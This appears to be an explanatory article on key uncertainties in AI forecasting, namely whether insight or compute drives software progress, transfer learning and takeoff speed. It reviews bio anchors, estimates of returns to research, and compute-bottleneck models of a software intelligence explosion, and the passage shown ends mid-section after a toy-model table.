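# Key uncertainties in AI forecasting: software versus hardware progress, transfer learning and takeoff speed

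## Three questions that matter more than the date of human-level AI

AI forecasting tries to estimate what future AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how they will affect the economy and people's safety. Forecasters usually try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as a human professional. They usually give a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Medians change a good deal. In three months, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, moved his estimate of when AI would take over all of a leading company's programming from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

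Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, argued in February 2023 that the date of human-level AI is the less interesting part of forecasting. His talk, *Why I think it's important to work on AI forecasting*, began with how often the picture of future AI had changed. He guessed that an informed observer in 2013 would have described a hand-written program that searches through possible actions and picks the best. By 2018, many expected a system that learns by trial and reward in a rich artificial world. In 2023, they expected something like a much larger ChatGPT. Barnett said this impression might be wrong. But if it is even roughly right, people who plan safety research around the current picture risk working on the wrong kind of system.

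The picture has changed again since Barnett's in 2023, which mainly covered learning from large bodies of data. In a 2025 article, the writer Benjamin Todd named four sources of progress: learning from large bodies of data, learning by trial and reward, extra computing while a model works on an answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Todd (2026) later scored that article in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

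Barnett proposed three other questions. Does AI improve mainly because people find better methods or because they have more computers? How much does learning one task help a machine with another? And how quickly will AI go from useful to far beyond human ability?

### What goes into an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge, cheap body of data such as text from the internet. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they care about. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make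 high-scoring behavior more likely.

A developer can build a better model by using more training compute or by using the same amount more efficiently. Software progress means improvements in algorithms and data that let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software since some reference date.

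Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 400 units, and its engineers have found methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. The new training run is equivalent to 1,200 of the old units, with chips contributing a factor of four and software a factor of three. The software figure is realistic, because *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months.

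### How the three questions connect

Effective compute measures how much software has improved, but not why. Barnett described two extreme explanations. In one, researchers find better algorithms by thinking, and cleverer researchers find better ones. AI that can do research would then improve the software that trains its successor, which would do even better research, and progress could accelerate without new chips. In the other, researchers try many ideas without much insight, most fail, and the number of successes depends on the number of experiments, each of which needs computing power. Clever AI would help less in that case, because its experiments would need the same chips. Barnett said he did not know which explanation was more plausible. Two years later, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) still listed the shortage of computing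 power among the strongest objections to runaway software progress.

Barnett's second question is about transfer, or how much learning one task or body of data improves performance on another. Pre-training on internet data helps a model with tasks for which few examples exist, much as studying psychology may help a person with economics. His test case was the general-purpose robot. Data on robots handling objects is scarce and expensive, and in 2023 skills learned in simulation transferred badly to real machines. If internet video or better simulations solve this problem, capable robots could follow soon after capable chatbots. If not, the world might have first-rate AI mathematicians before it has a robot as reliable as a small child. An economic explosion could then come years or decades after superhuman intellect, since very fast growth plausibly needs robots.

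The third question is takeoff speed, or how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman ability or impact. Forecasters measure it in several ways. Barnett cared about it because a slow takeoff gives society time to notice the dangers and put far more people to work on them, so today's specialists should focus on work those newcomers could not do.

The answers to the first two questions largely determine the third. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) treats takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, and Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about twelve years if only humans do the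 work, and about five if AI does a growing share of research and of other work in the economy. How much AI labour speeds up research can therefore change takeoff time by years, and that depends on whether insight or experiment drives software progress.

How well learning transfers between tasks affects the distance AI still has to cover. Davidson counts software and compute as inputs but, as he acknowledges, leaves out data and the environments in which models practise. If learning transfers poorly, each remaining task needs its own data, and adding compute doesn't bring it closer. Transfer also affects speed, because an AI that has practised on short programming exercises will accelerate research only if its skill extends to judging which experiments are worth running.

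### A forecast with one driver wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" shows how misjudging what drives progress affects a forecast date. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, where Davidson later built on it. She estimated when transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution, would arrive by asking when a developer could afford enough compute to train it. Compute seemed to be the input to track. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with Hernandez, of OpenAI, put the growth in compute for the largest training runs since 2012 at about 300,000-fold, while measured efficiency had improved by a factor in the tens.

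To estimate how much compute would be enough with 2020 methods, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There is no obviously right way to count this, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, an illustrated guide to her report, lists the options she considered. Counting one person's brain activity from birth to age 32 gave a median of about 10^28 FLOP, while counting the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons gave about 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed an artificial network with the processing power of a brain. She then projected the price of computing, the willingness to pay for it, and software efficiency, which she assumed would double every two to three years. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

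In February 2026, Scott Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late, though most of its parts were surprisingly sound. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she assumed software efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, and it rose by about 200%. By Alexander's figures, effective compute overall grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. He puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, which would take about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and a little under 12 at 10.7-fold.

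Cotra's estimate of the rate of software progress was much too low. She relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and his colleague Tom Brown, who had retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved every sixteen months, or efficiency rose by about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can tune their methods directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model nobody has built. Later research suggested that progress should be faster instead. Efficiency gains differ by as much as a factor of ten between tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task with few gains left in it, while work at the frontier had plenty. Cotra wrote that software was the component she had studied least,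 and when she released her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of its inputs were not well established.

Alexander also thinks that correcting software progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, but the recalculation he cites supports a weaker claim. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox (2025) put newer growth rates for both compute and software into Davidson's model, which had originally placed full automation of the economy around 2040. Applied cautiously, the new rates moved that date to late 2034. To reach late 2028, Crox also had to assume, as a rough guess, that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The wrong growth rates therefore explain perhaps half of the shift, and the rest comes from how far along AI already was, which nobody can measure well.

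*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) instead argues that test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, explains why progress sped up even as training compute grew more slowly. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times more than the last. Cotra's framework had no place for test-time compute. This diagnosis builds on an older complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that averaging several guesses about a process nobody understands does not produce a good estimate. One commenter replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot change the long-run trend much. Crox's figures suggest that Cotra's framework could account for much of the error without any new kind of input, but they do not establish which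 driver was responsible.

A reader of Alexander's post suspected that social pressure had determined the forecast date, and that with a correct figure for software progress, some other input would have shifted to keep the date respectable. Alexander answered that only one usable study of software progress existed at the time, so Cotra had little freedom in choosing that figure. The reader pointed out that when Cotra shortened her own forecast in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of them simply faster software. The point is fair for forecast dates in general, because many combinations of assumptions lead to the same year, and agreement on a year can hide complete disagreement about how AI improves.

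### Forecasting or informed speculation

A commenter under Barnett's talk objected to the word "forecasting". The commenter took it to mean starting from the rate at which similar past events occurred and adjusting it with judgement to reach a fairly precise number. Barnett had compared his work to climate modelling, but climate scientists have a long record of past climates and some understanding of what changed them, while AI researchers have no past AGIs to study. Barnett wanted "informed speculation", and the commenter doubted that it could reduce the uncertainty much.

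Barnett conceded that "informed speculation" might be more accurate, but said the term would confuse people because researchers already call such work AI forecasting. He agreed that climate researchers have far more data, but argued that the two kinds of forecasting are fundamentally similar and that some of Epoch's work produces numbers in the way the commenter wanted.

The objection is stronger against some of his questions than others. Transfer can be measured now, since researchers can train a model on cheap data, test it where data is expensive, and see how much the training helped. The role of experiments in software progress is harder to measure, but the record of which innovations worked, and at what scale, provides some evidence. Takeoff speed has no precedent, and errors in the other two estimates carry over into any estimate of it. Conventional forecasting does tolerably well on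 near and well-defined targets. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Even an accurate forecast of next year's score doesn't show whether chips or ideas produced it.

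Another commenter told Barnett that knowing the arrival of AGI to within a year would help people plan careers and help governments time export controls, but that nobody can be so precise. This seems right, and it doesn't undermine his case. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) includes the complaint that AI forecasters rarely tie their questions to a decision, but Barnett's questions do bear on decisions. A government that wants to slow AI should control access to chips if hardware drives progress, but if software does, it should look at where the best researchers work and how to influence them.

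Researchers who have tried to answer these questions fall roughly into three camps. Some think progress depends mainly on insight, so AI that could think well about AI would speed everything up. Others think it depends mainly on computing power, because ideas are easy to come up with but take a lot of computation to test. The third camp thinks it depends mainly on data, because someone has to provide the practice through which models become good at a task.

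## The view that research insight sets the pace

People who think insight sets the pace start from the fact that AI research is mental work. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965. He argued that designing machines is mental work, so a machine that outdid people at every kind of mental work would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would then design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

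Later writers split this idea according to what the AI improves. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic scenario as a loop in which AI improves AI software. Their other two loops run through chip design and manufacture. The software loop should be the fastest. In *Takeoff Forecast* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a company can train its next model with a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

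The fullest case for this view is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They suppose that AI becomes able to do every task in AI research and that the supply of chips then stops growing. If AI progress still accelerated because AI kept improving AI software, they would call it a software intelligence explosion. Holding the chip supply fixed isolates the effect of extra thinking, and it is a cautious assumption because in reality companies would keep buying chips.

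Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that could train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The world had perhaps a few hundred thousand human AI researchers at the time, and most of them did not work on the most advanced systems. The first AI researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, but Eth and Davidson expected better software to reduce that soon. They guessed that software efficiency, which they estimated was doubling about every six months, would start to double every month or two. Progress after that would depend on whether faster software improvement led to further acceleration.

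### How acceleration depends on r

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two such AIs on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which two AIs need three months to write. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, because the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce.

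Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the third four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress accelerates.

The return to research, or r, expresses this race as a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever put into the field, doubles once. The time each doubling takes follows from r in three steps:

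1. By definition, one doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so the running total of effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If that happens at every doubling, the new work each doubling needs is also 2^(1/r) times what the previous one needed.
2. AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the amount of research per month is proportional to the level of software. After each doubling, twice as much work gets done per month.
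3. Time is work divided by pace. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which equals 2^((1−r)/r).

At r = 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the first three take about 6, 4.2 and 3.0 months. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so the first three take 6, 12 and 24 months. If the r = 2 series continued forever, it would total about 20 months, after which software would be infinitely efficient. Nobody who holds this view expects that, because the formula leaves out the upper limit on real software's efficiency.

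The formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful work done in a month. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's efforts and wait for experiments to finish. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a more general version in which each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. Here, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. The simple formula is the case p = 1. Their median for p is 0.3, the product of 0.6 for duplicated effort and 0.5 for the share of software progress they credit to thinking rather than to experiment compute, the computing power used to try out ideas.

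With p = 0.3, the r = 2 example becomes 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months, and the r = 0.5 example becomes 6, 7.4 and 9.1 months. The threshold is still r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually.

An r below 1 can still mean fast progress for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate with the simple formula that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this roughly comparable to the yearly growth in AI capacity when they wrote, which also included gains from new chips.

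### Estimates of r

Human research also has a return, r, so forecasters can estimate it before AI takes over the work. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* found its best data in computer chess. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test many proposed changes, and Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure effort. The project also records how much stronger each change makes the program. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have given the same strength. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

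Epoch AI had only one average rate of software progress for each of four other fields, which it compared with growth in the number of people publishing papers. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates of r as 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. All four are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI reports an r of about 0.3 for the whole US economy. Returns to research therefore seem unusually high in software, and automating research in an average industry would not set off the same feedback loop.

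These fields are imperfect stand-ins for language models. The image-recognition figure also measures the cost of training a model, whereas fitting more AI researchers onto the same chips requires a fall in the cost of running one. That mismatch may be small, since OpenAI researchers found that the two costs fell at almost the same rate in image recognition. Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition figure anyway and adjust it step by step:

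| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| Up, because efficient training also gives smarter models | 2.8 |
| Up, because fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Down, because experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because no larger scale of hardware arrives with easy discoveries of its own | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns worsen as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

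They use 1.2 as their median and let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the adjustments are judgement calls. To get from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, they had to decide how many extra copies of an AI would be as useful as a smarter one. They chose a factor of 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5. Without that factor, the same adjustments give about 0.6, well below the threshold. Eth and Davidson's range, after allowing for fixed chips, is 0.5 to 2.

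Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 partly because software and research effort have both grown quickly. Dividing one fast growth rate by the other gives a number near 1, so a modest error in either rate can move the estimate above or below 1. Measurements of research effort are also poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got a central estimate above 1 for language models when they measured effort by counting papers on language processing. That count misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models borrowed from image recognition. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they give imply an r of about 0.96, but this measure leaves out academic research. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as they think likely, including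 it would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill have a more fundamental concern about the equation behind these estimates. Economists designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. And it usually represents better software as more copies of the same AI, although unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, would achieve very little. Davidson and Houlden address this last problem by counting any improvement in ability as a "doubling" if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. That makes r meaningful for smarter AI,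 but much harder to measure.

### How faster past progress would raise r

A researcher who underestimates how fast software has improved will underestimate r in the same proportion. The estimates for language models assume that the training compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year, or 1.6 halvings. In a 2026 article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, or 3.3 halvings. With that rate and the same figures for research effort, r would be about 2.1 times as large. The OpenAI-based estimate would rise from 0.96, at which progress slows very gradually, to 2.0, at which each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last in the simple formula.

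Revising one input changed the estimate a lot, and that input is very uncertain. Ho's 80% range for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. Combined with the same OpenAI figures, that range would put r between 0.6 and 3.4.

An underestimate of this kind made Cotra's 2020 forecast too late. In the feedback-loop model, it could hide an explosion altogether.

However, Ho notes that progress may have sped up only recently, in which case the new, higher rate shouldn't be compared with research effort from earlier years. He also thinks much of the measured gain may have come from growing training compute rather than from research, which would make r lower than it looks. After weighing both corrections, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

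### Ceilings on efficiency

Software cannot improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at some ceiling, where more research achieves nothing. To guess how far away the ceiling is, they compare AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations. The gap is four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six to reflect the uncertainty.

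Human learning is probably not the limit either. People take in few examples relative to the number of connections in their brains, and an AI researcher spends much of life learning things unrelated to AI. Each connection in the brain also adjusts using only nearby signals, whereas an artificial network can adjust all its connections together. Davidson and Houlden guess that such improvements would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. This puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researcher, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

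In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

With this ceiling included, Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that they produce more than ten. Acceleration contributes little at the median settings of r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, because each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, and r drops below 1 after about seven doublings. Most of the gain comes from the initial jump, when automated researchers first arrive and make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Ten years of progress in one would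 usually require both a distant ceiling and an r that stays high until software nears that ceiling.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a faster forecast without relying much on r. They asked how long humans alone, with fixed computing power, would take to get from one milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up the work at each stage:

| Starting point | Years for humans alone to reach the next milestone (median) | Speed-up from AI at the starting point |
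|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the best human programmers, but faster and cheaper | 4 | 5-fold |
| AI that matches the best human AI researchers, but faster and cheaper | 19 | 25-fold |
| AI vastly better than any human at AI research | 95 | 250-fold |

The next milestone after the last row is AI vastly better than people at every mental task. The work gets about five times harder at each stage, but the speed-up grows at least as fast, so research that would take humans more than a century takes a median of about one year. Like r, this forecast weighs rising difficulty against a growing workforce, but it uses judgement instead of historical growth rates. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies heavily on intuition, and their 80% range for reaching the final milestone runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The AI Futures Project published a revised model in December 2025.

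### The time training takes

Training time may also limit how fast software improves. Leading models have needed months of pre-training, and if every generation of AI researcher needs the same, each cycle of AI improving AI will take at least that long. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, it could cut the length of a run to a third and still have a 10-fold gain left for a more powerful model.

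If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, the limit is eight months. When Davidson and Houlden added training time to their simulation, the probabilities changed by at most two percentage points, partly because their estimate of the initial speed-up already allowed for it.

On this reasoning, training runs would delay an explosion but not prevent one. But this holds only if r stays above 1 while companies spend part of every gain on shorter runs, and Eth and Davidson accept that this may be impossible. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that the stock of chips stays fixed once AI can do all AI research and that nobody deliberately slows progress.

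## The view that experiments and computing power set the pace

People who think computing power sets the pace respond to Good by arguing that machine learning is experimental. Researchers can seldom predict whether an idea will help, so they have to train a model with it to find out.

Suppose one idea in fifty works, and a company has enough chips to test ten ideas a day. It will find an improvement about every five days. Hiring ten times as many researchers makes the list of untested ideas longer, but the company still runs ten tests a day. Better researchers help because they drop bad ideas early. If they raise the success rate to one in twenty-five, improvements come twice as often. But nobody can choose perfectly. Once researchers choose as well as they can, the success rate falls as the easy improvements run out, and only more chips can keep up the pace. Davidson, who doubts the conclusion,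 sets out much the same reasoning in his article for Forethought. Companies behave as though tests matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

### An improvement without an explanation

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) is a well-known example of trial and error. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tested changes to the feed-forward layers of the Transformer, the standard design for language models. Such a layer multiplies its input by a grid of learned numbers, applies a simple function to each result, and multiplies the results by another grid. A gated layer computes two sets of results from the same input and multiplies them together, number by number, so that one set can scale the other up or down. Other researchers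 had proposed gating with one function in 2016. Shazeer tried several more, and made each gated layer a third narrower so that every version used the same amount of computing.

He trained eight versions to fill in missing stretches of text and measured their error on text they had not seen. All five gated versions beat all three ungated ones, with errors of 1.633 to 1.663 against 1.677 to 1.683. Runs an eighth as long would not have shown one of these differences, because in them the 2016 version of gating roughly tied with GELU, an ungated function (1.982 against 1.983). After full training, it was clearly ahead.

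Shazeer offered no theory of why gating worked, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Developers widely adopted gated layers. Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still described the reasons as unclear and proposed an explanation. A network learns some patterns in its data much faster than others, and the slowest ones slow training down. They showed that in a simplified two-layer network, gating narrows the gap between the fastest and slowest, so training error falls sooner. They found that gating has little effect on how well the model applies what it has learned to new data.

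So the explanation came long after the experiment, as the trial-and-error view would predict. But Shazeer's experiment was small. The step times he reported suggest that each full run took about 22 hours on a cluster of 32 processor cores, and the result carried over to vastly larger models. If most discoveries were like this one, a company with millions of AI researchers could run huge numbers of small tests, and a shortage of chips would hardly slow it down. Chips would limit discovery only if the results of small tests often failed to hold for large models.

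There is some evidence that new training methods need to be tested at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in Anson Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI). According to *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among the model's developers, one of them said that the team made several "very large" trial runs to reduce the risks of the real one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers) during training. Most of the gains that earlier papers had reported over AdamW, the usual baseline, disappeared once the researchers tuned every method equally carefully. The optimizers' rankings often changed during a run. Even the best alternatives had only a small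 advantage over AdamW, and it shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

Small tests can also miss good ideas. Ho's examples are training on human feedback and training models to reason at length before answering. Both would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, although people could have thought of them, or did, when models were still small.

The compute needed for experiments can determine which model a company builds. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that this was partly because OpenAI would have needed too much time or too much experiment compute to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

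These examples involve two different shortages, which people often confuse. A shortage of experiment compute slows the discovery of innovations, while a shortage of training compute limits what a company gains from innovations it has already discovered. Cunningham and colleagues treat them as separate bottlenecks, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

### How scarce experiments could cap progress

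Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one is of limited use without more of the other, as with drivers and lorries. If research labour and experiment compute are complements, adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips speeds up progress only so far. Forethought borrows a standard formula from economics to show how far:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The weight α is the importance of compute relative to labour at the starting point. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and is negative when they are complements.

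If K and L both equal 1 today, Y also equals 1. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while the chips stay fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, α is one half and the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|). At ρ = −0.2 that is 2^5, or 32, so even infinitely many researchers could make progress only 32 times faster. The table gives the speed-up for several values of ρ.

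| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Davidson was responding to an earlier Epoch AI article, which had taken ρ = −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. He could not reconstruct the exact figure, but a ceiling of about six leaves little room for an explosion, especially since ideas keep getting harder to find.

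The weight α, which he treats as a minor matter, changes the ceilings a good deal. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put the weight on compute at about two-thirds, based on how companies divide their research spending. At ρ = −0.2, this lowers the ceiling from 32 to between seven and eight. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, they calculate that fixed chips would cut the return to research to a third, which puts all their estimates of that return below the threshold for an explosion.

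### Why the cap might be high

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but he doesn't think they can safely be applied to AI research. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. Longer-run studies also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that extra workers have too little equipment to be of much use until firms invent ways of working with less equipment per worker. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to invent such methods in days or weeks.

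Data of this kind also measure only the effect of adding more workers, while AIs doing research would become cleverer and faster as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times faster. That is only a guess by eight people, but if it is right, human talent alone could take a company past the ceiling of 5.7 that ρ = −0.4 implies.

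Davidson also questions whether compute is the right input to hold fixed, because researchers need experiments, and efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Clever researchers can stop failing runs early, design tests that reveal more, and use a series of small runs to predict how an idea will behave in a large one. Some ways of improving AI, such as building better software for letting a model use tools, need few big experiments. A company can take whichever route works best, so a bottleneck would have to block all of them to hold back progress.

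His argument that low ceilings are implausible in themselves is weaker. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress tenfold at most, and even a thirtyfold limit seems low to him. The argument rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic can accept that the ceiling is low.

A commenter on Forethought's article pointed out that the formula is symmetric, so if a shortage of chips can make extra researchers useless, a shortage of researchers can make extra chips useless. The commenter estimated that over 13 years, compute for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude and labour on frontier research by three or four. If the two were in balance at the start and ρ is −0.4, labour should now be so scarce that doubling a company's chips would speed up progress by less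 than 2%. That is hard to reconcile with how much companies spend on chips. Davidson found this argument "pretty compelling" and shifted further towards the view that ρ is above −0.2.

Another commenter replied that computing had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher even if the two were poor substitutes. Measuring ρ therefore requires comparing the change in computing per researcher with the change in the price of computing relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu (2025) did this for four leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their two ways of setting up the calculation gave conflicting answers.

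The bottleneck argument is stronger if K is revised to count only experiments close in size to the largest training runs, say at 1% of their compute. A company with 1,000 units of compute and a largest run of 100 units has enough compute for 1,000 such experiments. If its compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it still has enough for only 1,000. Counted this way, K has therefore not grown by eight orders of magnitude, and Davidson guesses that it has shrunk a little. More efficient software doesn't increase K as long as the company keeps using the same share of its chips for its largest run.

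In his article, Davidson argued that if large experiments were a true bottleneck, progress would have slowed over the past decade as they became scarcer. He was more cautious in the comments, where he suggested that effective research labour had perhaps grown only about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated effort and falling average quality. With ρ = −0.4, that much growth would make experiments scarcer relative to labour without stopping progress, an outcome he thought roughly realistic.

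The first commenter also offered a thought experiment that applies to both versions. A company has OpenAI's chips but is staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's staff, and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would surely progress much more slowly, perhaps ten times more slowly. Researchers who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should then speed up progress by a similar amount, unless the benefits of faster and better thinking happen to stop at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against the revised version, though not a decisive one. A defender can answer that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more.

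### Innovations that need large training runs

The discussion so far concerns finding improvements. The other shortage would remain even if AI researchers could tell good ideas from bad without running experiments.

An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. An innovation is scale-dependent if that factor grows with training compute. Scaling experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues prompted Cunningham and colleagues to illustrate the consequences with a toy model. Forecasters usually assume that C = A × T, where C is capability, A is software quality and T is training compute. In the toy model, C = min(A, T) × T, so better software raises capability only while A is below T.

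| Software quality A | Training compute T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

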